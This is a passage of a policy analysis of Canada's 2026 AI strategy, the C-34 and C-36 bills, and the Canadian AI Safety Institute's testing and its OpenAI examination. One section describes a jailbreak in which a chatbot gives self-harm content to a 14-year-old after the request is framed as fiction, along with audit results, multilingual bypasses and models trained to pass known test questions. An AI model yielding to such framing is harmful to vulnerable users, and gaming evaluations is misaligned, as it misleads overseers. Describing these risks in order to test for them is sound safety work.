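The strategy, ISED's *Canada’s National Artificial Intelligence Strategy*, followed in June. The first of its six pillars, "Protecting Canadians and safeguarding our democracy", covers most of the safety theme. The government calls trust its "north star" in the strategy, mainly because it expects people to avoid technology they consider dangerous. It wants to raise the share of businesses using AI from 12% to 60% by 2034.

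The government describes low literacy and low trust as "the binding constraints" on deeper use of AI, but it also cites a Statistics Canada finding that 78% of firms without AI do not see how it would benefit the goods or services they provide. A safety law will not lead companies to adopt AI if they see no use for it. Pillar 1 could therefore protect people well and still contribute little to the 60% target.

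The legal commitments are the firmest part of Pillar 1. The government promised a new private-sector privacy law and online safety laws, and it promised to protect elections from AI-enabled misinformation and foreign interference. It also said it would continue its review of the Privacy Act, which covers the government's own use of personal information. Pillar 1 does not promise a general AI law like AIDA.

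The language on transparency is much weaker. Canada "will work on" capabilities such as watermarking, which embeds a signal in AI-generated content so that software can recognize it. The strategy sets no deadline and places no duty on anyone, whereas Owen and Wells had wanted companies to be required to label AI-generated content.

A new Canada Trusted AI Certification program is meant to help people identify trustworthy products. It is similar to Blais's voluntary label, but the government has not yet explained who would test the products or whether companies would have to take part. The government also promised to renew funding for the Standards Council of Canada's AI program. Certification depends on standards work because auditors testing the same product need to agree on what counts as a pass. The label would also need a sponsor people trust. BetaKit cited an Abacus Data poll in which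 52% of Canadians lacked confidence that Ottawa's oversight of AI would keep the public safe.

The remaining safety commitments in the pillar include more money for the Canadian AI Safety Institute, work with frontier AI companies, and new AI tools against fraud and cyberattacks. Opposition parties were unimpressed, and CFJC Today's *New $2.3B federal AI strategy looks to close ‘adoption gap’* (2026) quotes the deputy Conservative leader, Melissa Lantsman, as saying that the promised privacy and safety were "nowhere to be found in the document". The government introduced bills on both subjects within two weeks of the strategy's release, so officials must have done most of the drafting beforehand.

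### The online safety and privacy bills

Marc Miller, the culture minister, introduced Bill C-34, the Safe Social Media Act, on 10 June 2026, according to the Parliament of Canada. The bill covers social media and AI chatbots. According to the Government of Canada's *Bill C-34, the Safe Social Media Act*, a new Digital Safety Commission would audit companies, issue orders and impose penalties. All regulated services would have to build in protections for children and publish digital safety plans.

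Other duties depend on the type of service. Social media companies would have to remove child sexual abuse material and non-consensual intimate images, including deepfakes, and label AI-generated content. Chatbot companies would have to reduce the risk that their products communicate harmful content or behave harmfully, and have emergency measures ready for a crisis.

C-34 was not yet law in early December. *Has the Government Read Its Own Bill?* (Geist, 2026) reported that the House of Commons heritage committee had planned at least 16 hours of hearings, starting in mid-November. By 5 December, one day of testimony remained, and amendments were to follow in the new year (MediaPolicy.ca, *The Safe Social Media Act is primed for amendments*, 2026). Miller said he was open to "reasonable" changes (Karadeglija, *Government open to amending digital safety bill*, 2026). The government has a majority,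 so it can decide which amendments pass.

Solomon tabled the privacy bill, C-36, on 15 June. It would replace the current private-sector law with a Protecting Privacy and Consumer Data Act. Parliament Audit's *Canada's New Privacy Bill Carries the Biggest Penalties in Its History* (2026) lists new rights about automated decisions and fines of up to $25 million or 5% of global revenue, the same ceiling as in Bill C-27. The act is unlikely to take effect before about 2030.

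The bill would also recognize privacy as a fundamental right and set higher standards for handling children's data, according to The Canadian Press' *Ottawa introduces privacy bill covering children's data, right to request deletion* (2026). It would restrict companies' use of personal data to set individual prices, according to Stan's *Canada proposes privacy overhaul that would curb surveillance pricing* (2026). Because it is a general privacy law, it would presumably regulate how chatbot companies handle data, not how their products behave. C-36 was still before Parliament in mid-September, when Rijo's *Canada's Bill C-36 sets $10 million privacy fines as Parliament returns* (2026) expected the fall session to decide whether it would pass.

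The same regulator would oversee online safety and privacy, according to Global News' *How the federal government's proposed digital regulator would work*. People would not have to work out which office should handle a complaint. But the campaign group OpenMedia objects in *Fix Bill C-36* that the bill moves enforcement from the independent Privacy Commissioner to a body that reports to the AI minister, who is also trying to attract investment. Owen had wanted one regulator for social media and consumer AI, but he expected it to work alongside the Privacy Commissioner.

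### Proposals and policy compared

In this table, "adopted" includes ideas that exist only in a bill or as a promise in the strategy. "Absent" means not mentioned in Pillar 1 or in the government's main descriptions of the bills.

| Proposal | Proposed by | Outcome | Government action |
|---|---|---|---|
| One regulator for social media and consumer AI | Owen | Adopted | Digital Safety Commission, in C-34 |
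| Crisis protocols for chatbots | Owen, Adeyemi | Adopted | Emergency measures, in C-34 |
| Right to have personal data deleted | Owen | Adopted | Deletion right, in C-36 |
| Trust label | Blais (adoption theme) | Adopted | Canada Trusted AI Certification; details to come |
| Three safety duties for AI companies | Owen | Partly adopted | C-34 gives chatbot companies two of them, but not the duty to remove content |
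| Compulsory labels and watermarks | Owen, Wells | Partly adopted | Labelling duty for social media companies; only a promise to "work on" watermarking |
| Human review of automated decisions | Owen | Partly adopted | C-36 creates rights concerning such decisions |
| Risk tiers with red lines | Wells | Absent | No general AI law planned |
| Ban on emotional companions for under-18s | Wells | Absent | C-34 allows age limits, but the planned minimum of 16 is for social media accounts |
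| Taxonomy of measurable harms | Pineau | Absent | C-34 has its own list of seven kinds of harmful content |
| Ban on real-time biometric surveillance; equity commission | Adeyemi | Absent | A general promise to protect vulnerable groups from algorithmic bias |

Owen's proposals most closely matched what the government adopted, but that does not prove he influenced it. He had built his plan on Bill C-63, so the government had already proposed the Commission and the three duties. The government also reconvened an expert group on online safety between March and May 2026 and consulted the industry. If Owen did have an influence, it was most likely on the extension to chatbots, since C-63 dealt with social media. But officials could have taken that idea from California's law or from news reports about chatbots and suicide.

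A simpler explanation for most of the results in the table is that the successful proposals could go into privacy and online safety bills the government already wanted to pass. Wells's red lines and Adeyemi's bans would probably have needed a separate AI law, which the government had decided not to write.

### One proposal from start to finish: children and chatbots

Owen and Adeyemi had both asked for crisis protocols like those in California's SB 243, and Adeyemi also wanted chatbots to remind minors that they were talking to an AI.

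Neither idea appears in ISED's passages on safety. The public consultation was unlikely to fill the gap, because few minors are known to have answered it. The government returned to the subject in its strategy, promising legal tools to "ensure that interactions with chatbots are safe". The Prime Minister's launch announcement was more specific, promising an online safety regime for users of chatbots as well as social media.

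C-34 followed six days later. Its crisis protocols would cover self-harm, suicide and violence, according to The Canadian Press' *Feds’ AI bill good ‘first step’ but safety advocates say more work* (2026). ISED's summary was therefore a poor guide to what the government would do. Officials had the full reports and plenty of other advice, so a proposal left out of the summary could still end up in a bill.

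The bill may not deal with the slower harm that worried Adeyemi, a child's emotional dependence on a chatbot. A companion app could keep a lonely 14-year-old talking for hours without producing any of the seven kinds of harmful content. The duty to reduce "harmful behaviour" by chatbots might cover this, depending on how the regulator interprets it. The government's overview of the bill does not mention Adeyemi's reminder.

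BD&P's *Safe Social Media Act Tabled in the House of Commons* notes that future regulations will largely determine which services the act covers. Geist (2026), in *Fixing the Safe Social Media Act*, told the committee on 1 December that the bill left 50 key decisions for later, 19 to cabinet and 31 to a Commission that does not yet exist. Leaving these decisions for later can help the rules keep up with chatbots, which change faster than Parliament can amend a law. But it also means that MPs are voting on child protection without knowing which design features companies will have to build.

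Emily Laidlaw of the University of Calgary suggested to the committee that the act state that safety plans must deal with addictive design and "interactive safeguards", among other things. If this applied to chatbots as well as social media, it would bring the bill closer to addressing Adeyemi's concern. Miller did not take up the suggestion when he appeared.

MediaPolicy.ca reported that the main controversy at the hearings was the ban on social media accounts for under-16s. Owen also testified, and the exchange it quoted was about whether platforms should amplify hate speech. Chatbots deserve more of the committee's attention than this coverage suggests, because some teenagers who lose their accounts will probably spend more time talking to chatbots.

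## The role of the Canadian AI Safety Institute

The Canadian AI Safety Institute (CAISI) is a federal research office within ISED that studies and tests AI models. It has existed since November 2024, before the task force, and is separate from it. Bill C-34's regulator does not exist yet. CAISI has no known power to compel companies to do anything, and this lack of power became a practical problem after a mass shooting in British Columbia in February 2026.

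François-Philippe Champagne, then the industry minister, launched CAISI in Montreal with $50 million over five years. The Government of Canada's *Canada launches Canadian Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute* (2024) lists the institute, AIDA and the voluntary code as parts of one plan. AIDA lapsed eight weeks after the launch, but CAISI continued.

### What CAISI does

An office at ISED oversees the research agenda and works with similar institutes abroad, but much of the research happens elsewhere. CIFAR received $27 million to fund independent researchers, according to *Government of Canada announces Canadian AI Safety Institute* (Brooks, 2024). The National Research Council, a federal research agency, runs projects on the government's own priorities, such as cybersecurity.

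The Canadian Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute describes its goal as advancing "the science of AI safety" so that governments can understand the risks of advanced systems and act on them. It includes fraud and impersonation among those risks, along with systems that could be dangerous or hinder human oversight. The institute therefore addresses some risks that the safety theme mostly did not.

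ISED's *Question Period Note* (2025), a briefing for Solomon, lists the early projects. CIFAR had awarded ten grants for high-risk research and set up two longer collaborations, one on AI-generated material entering the justice system and the other on models that work poorly for speakers of some dialects. The National Research Council had begun 13 projects on subjects such as deepfake detection and autonomous AI agents.

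CAISI also joined multilingual model tests led by Singapore and the United Kingdom, and contributed work in Cantonese, Farsi and Telugu. Such tests matter because a model that refuses a dangerous request in English may answer it in another language. The participating institutes published results at the Paris AI summit in February 2025, but ISED's note does not include scores or name the models. The government's descriptions of CAISI mostly list topics and partners, so they are poor evidence of how good its research is.

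### No power to compel

Mark Schaan, a senior ISED official, told senators in February 2026 that privacy law and the regulators for finance, transport and health already covered some uses of AI (Standing Senate Committee on Social Affairs, Science and Technology, *Evidence*, 2026). Those powers belong to bodies other than CAISI. CAISI describes its own work as research, joint testing and guidance, and does not mention inspections, orders or fines.

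CAISI can test any product on public sale, but it needs a company's agreement to see anything else. It has signed a memorandum of understanding with Cohere, Pineau's employer, to work together on safety research and testing. A company may well be more candid with researchers who cannot fine it, but it can also decide what to show them and when to stop.

### Separate advice, and Bruce's proposals

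The Safe and Secure AI Advisory Group, which is attached to the government's Advisory Council on Artificial Intelligence, predates the task force. ISED describes the group's mandate as advising on risks from the development and use of AI across the economy. In October 2026 Prime Minister Carney added a National Council on Artificial Intelligence, whose members will also advise on making AI safer. Three standing bodies can now advise the government on AI safety, but none has the power to give orders to companies.

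The published accounts of the four safety reports do not mention a task for CAISI. BetaKit's digest of all 32 reports mentions the institute only in the entry for Shelly Bruce, who served under the security theme. The digest gives each member about three points, so one of the four safety members may have mentioned CAISI in passing. It was evidently not central to their plans, perhaps because Owen, Wells and Adeyemi were asking for bodies that would do a different job.

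Bruce used to head the Communications Security Establishment, Canada's electronic intelligence and cybersecurity agency. She wanted the government to add security to CAISI's mandate. She also proposed minimum security requirements for companies that run large or widely used models, Hemmadi reported. These companies would have to set up cyber defences, commission independent assessments, keep a record of every component in their systems, and report critical incidents and "near-misses".

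Near-misses are valuable because they expose a weakness before anyone gets hurt. Companies have more reason to keep quiet about near-misses than about other events, which is a good argument for making the reports compulsory. Bruce's proposal was about security, though, and might not have covered a chatbot that encouraged a user to commit violence. Cari Covent, another task force member, proposed a national system to track and investigate AI failures beyond security, such as self-driving car accidents. Together, the two proposals would have given CAISI's researchers far more evidence about what goes wrong in real use.

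### One unsafe chatbot, two kinds of body

Suppose a chatbot refuses to discuss methods of self-harm with a 14-year-old until the child says the question is for a story. CAISI could find this flaw without the company's help by trying many versions of the request on the public product. It could then publish the failure rate, warn the company and advise the minister.

Owen's centre at McGill, the Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy, has run tests of this kind. Its *Online Harms AI Audit* found that Google's Gemini app produced usable self-harm content about a fictional 14-year-old in two of six attempts, while Anthropic's Claude refused every reworded request. With so few attempts, Gemini's true failure rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 4% to 78%. The centre concluded that voluntary safeguards were inconsistent and that a law like C-34 should set minimum standards. Owen had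 favoured regulation before the audit, but wide differences between products are a fair reason to want a common minimum.

A larger test would narrow the range, but it could not show how many Canadian children had received such answers, or whether the company had known and done nothing. Owen's proposed commission could demand the usage data and internal safety reports, order the company to fix the fault and penalize it for refusing. The commission would then need someone to check that the fix worked, which CAISI's testers could do.

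### The examination of OpenAI

On 10 February 2026 an 18-year-old killed eight people, six of them children, in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, and then died by suicide. OpenAI had shut down one of the shooter's ChatGPT accounts the previous June. In a letter to Solomon, OpenAI said that an automated system had detected the account and that human reviewers had then considered whether to refer it to the police. The company did not alert the police before the attack, and the shooter got around the ban with a second account.

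Solomon spoke to Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, on 4 March. Solomon announced afterwards that he would ask CAISI to examine the company's model and advise his office, according to paNOW's *OpenAI agrees to strengthen safeguards following B.C. mass shooting* (2026). The Logic's *Ottawa demands OpenAI revisit ChatGPT messages flagged for safety reasons* described CAISI's task as assessing OpenAI's new safety protocols.

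By testing the model, CAISI could learn how ChatGPT responds to someone planning violence, but not why OpenAI's staff had decided against calling the police, which was the failure that led to the meeting. To learn that, CAISI needed the company's internal procedures, including the threshold for a referral.

It is unclear how much of this CAISI obtained. On 10 April, Solomon said that it had gained access to all of OpenAI's protocols and was working on a report, according to *AI safety institute looking at OpenAI protocols* (Karadeglija, 2026). But on 30 April, eight weeks after the minister's request, he said that the process was not finished. Narcity's *Ottawa to wait for OpenAI info on Tumbler Ridge* quoted him as saying that CAISI was still working out "the parameters of exactly what they're going to get". The talks covered sensitive information about algorithms.

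The examination appears to have depended on that request and OpenAI's consent. Solomon had some leverage because he could threaten new rules, and he had warned the company to "protect our children or the hammer comes down". But he also said in April that the government had to see what was in the protocols before it could regulate. If ministers had held to that, OpenAI could have delayed regulation by being slow to disclose them. In fact, ministers introduced C-34 six weeks later and included chatbots, which they had still been undecided about at the end of April.

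After the March meeting, OpenAI promised to set up a direct contact with the Royal Canadian Mounted Police and refer users in distress to local services, according to BetaKit's *OpenAI sets new safety standards following Solomon meeting*. It also promised a report on its new systems for identifying high-risk users. Political pressure led to these promises before CAISI had examined anything.

CAISI does not appear to have published any findings. In September, Mark Follman, a journalist at the American magazine Mother Jones, gave the first public description of what was in the shooter's two accounts. OpenAI declined to answer his questions, including whether its systems had ever flagged the second account, according to *Ottawa says Tumbler Ridge ChatGPT report raises ‘serious questions’ about OpenAI* (Vennavally-Rao, 2026). The company has said that it now detects repeat offenders better and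 would refer the first account to the police if it found that account today.

CAISI may have learned more and told Solomon in private. If so, the public cannot check what it found or whether OpenAI's changes are adequate. A regulator with Owen's data powers could have required OpenAI to answer questions about the second account and penalized it for refusing. The regulator might still not have prevented the attack, because it would not have been reading the shooter's messages in June 2025. Its best chance would have been to audit OpenAI's referral threshold before a case like this arose.

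### More money and uncertain access

In AI for All, ISED promised $50 million to expand CAISI so that it could track emerging risks, do more technical research and carry out "transparent evaluations of AI models". The amount is the same as in 2024, but it seems to be new money. Solomon called it "another $50 million" in November, according to *Minister shares concerns about ‘frontier of AI’* (Jäger, 2026), which would bring the total to $100 million. The strategy does not specify a spending period, so the annual budget could double or rise by much less.

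The promise of transparency addresses the main weakness of the OpenAI examination. In July 2026 CAISI published its first blog post, which advises evaluators on what to report so that others can understand and trust their results. Following that advice will be harder when a company has supplied confidential material, because the company may insist on secrecy as a condition of access. There are also good reasons to withhold some details, since a developer that knows the exact test questions can train a model to pass them, and a full description of a dangerous failure could help someone reproduce it. CAISI could still publish which models it tested, how much access it had and whether the company had a say in the wording.

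The government also plans to work "proactively" with companies that build the most advanced models to protect Canadians from cyber and national security threats. Canada's position was weak in April 2026, when Anthropic limited the release of Claude Mythos, a model it considered dangerous in the hands of hackers. The UK's AI Security Institute tested Mythos and found that it could attack poorly protected systems in a simulation without human help, but could not determine whether it would succeed against well-defended ones. *Canada can withstand cybersecurity risks posed by Mythos, Solomon says* (Osman and Hemmadi, 2026) reported that no Canadian department was on the access list at that point. Solomon cited CAISI's capabilities as a reason for confidence, but would not say whether he had asked for access.

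Even the British institute cannot count on access to new models. In September, *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) described reports that neither company would let the institute test its new models. This matters for Canada because it has tied some of its testing to Britain's. In July 2025, CAISI and the UK institute agreed to a $1 million partnership on alignment, the problem of making AI systems do what people intend. The two governments renewed their wider cooperation on 13 October 2026, during Solomon's visit to London, according to ISED's *Canada and the United Kingdom Renew Their Partnership on Artificial Intelligence Security* (2026). The Cabinet Office's *UK-Canada renewed AI security partnership* (2026) lists shared information on risks, coordinated evaluations and possible staff exchanges. Cooperation can spread the cost and expertise of testing, but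 it does not help the institutes test a model that neither can access.

In November, Canada signed an international declaration on AI safety and security along with other countries and developers including Anthropic, OpenAI and Cohere (Nichols, 2026, *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security*).

Solomon has also been seeking a more permanent arrangement. On 22 September he said he had spoken to his G7 counterparts about a "technology stability board" to evaluate AI models before release, according to BNN Bloomberg's *Minister says he's working with G7 to set up AI safety organization* (2026). Carney had suggested a body like the Financial Stability Board, through which governments and central banks coordinate financial rules. When asked the next day whether Canada was leading the effort, Solomon cited its domestic bills and $150 million for Yoshua Bengio's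 work on safer AI, according to paNOW's *AI minister says Canada working ‘alongside’ partners on AI safety* (2026). In November he still described the board as a proposal, and had added incident reporting to its possible tasks.

The Financial Stability Board's recommendations are not legally binding, and it relies on its members to carry them out. A technology board that worked the same way would need national regulators that could hold back an AI model after a bad result. Canada requires approval for an AI medical device before anyone can sell it, as Solomon pointed out in November, but CAISI has no such power over a general-purpose model.
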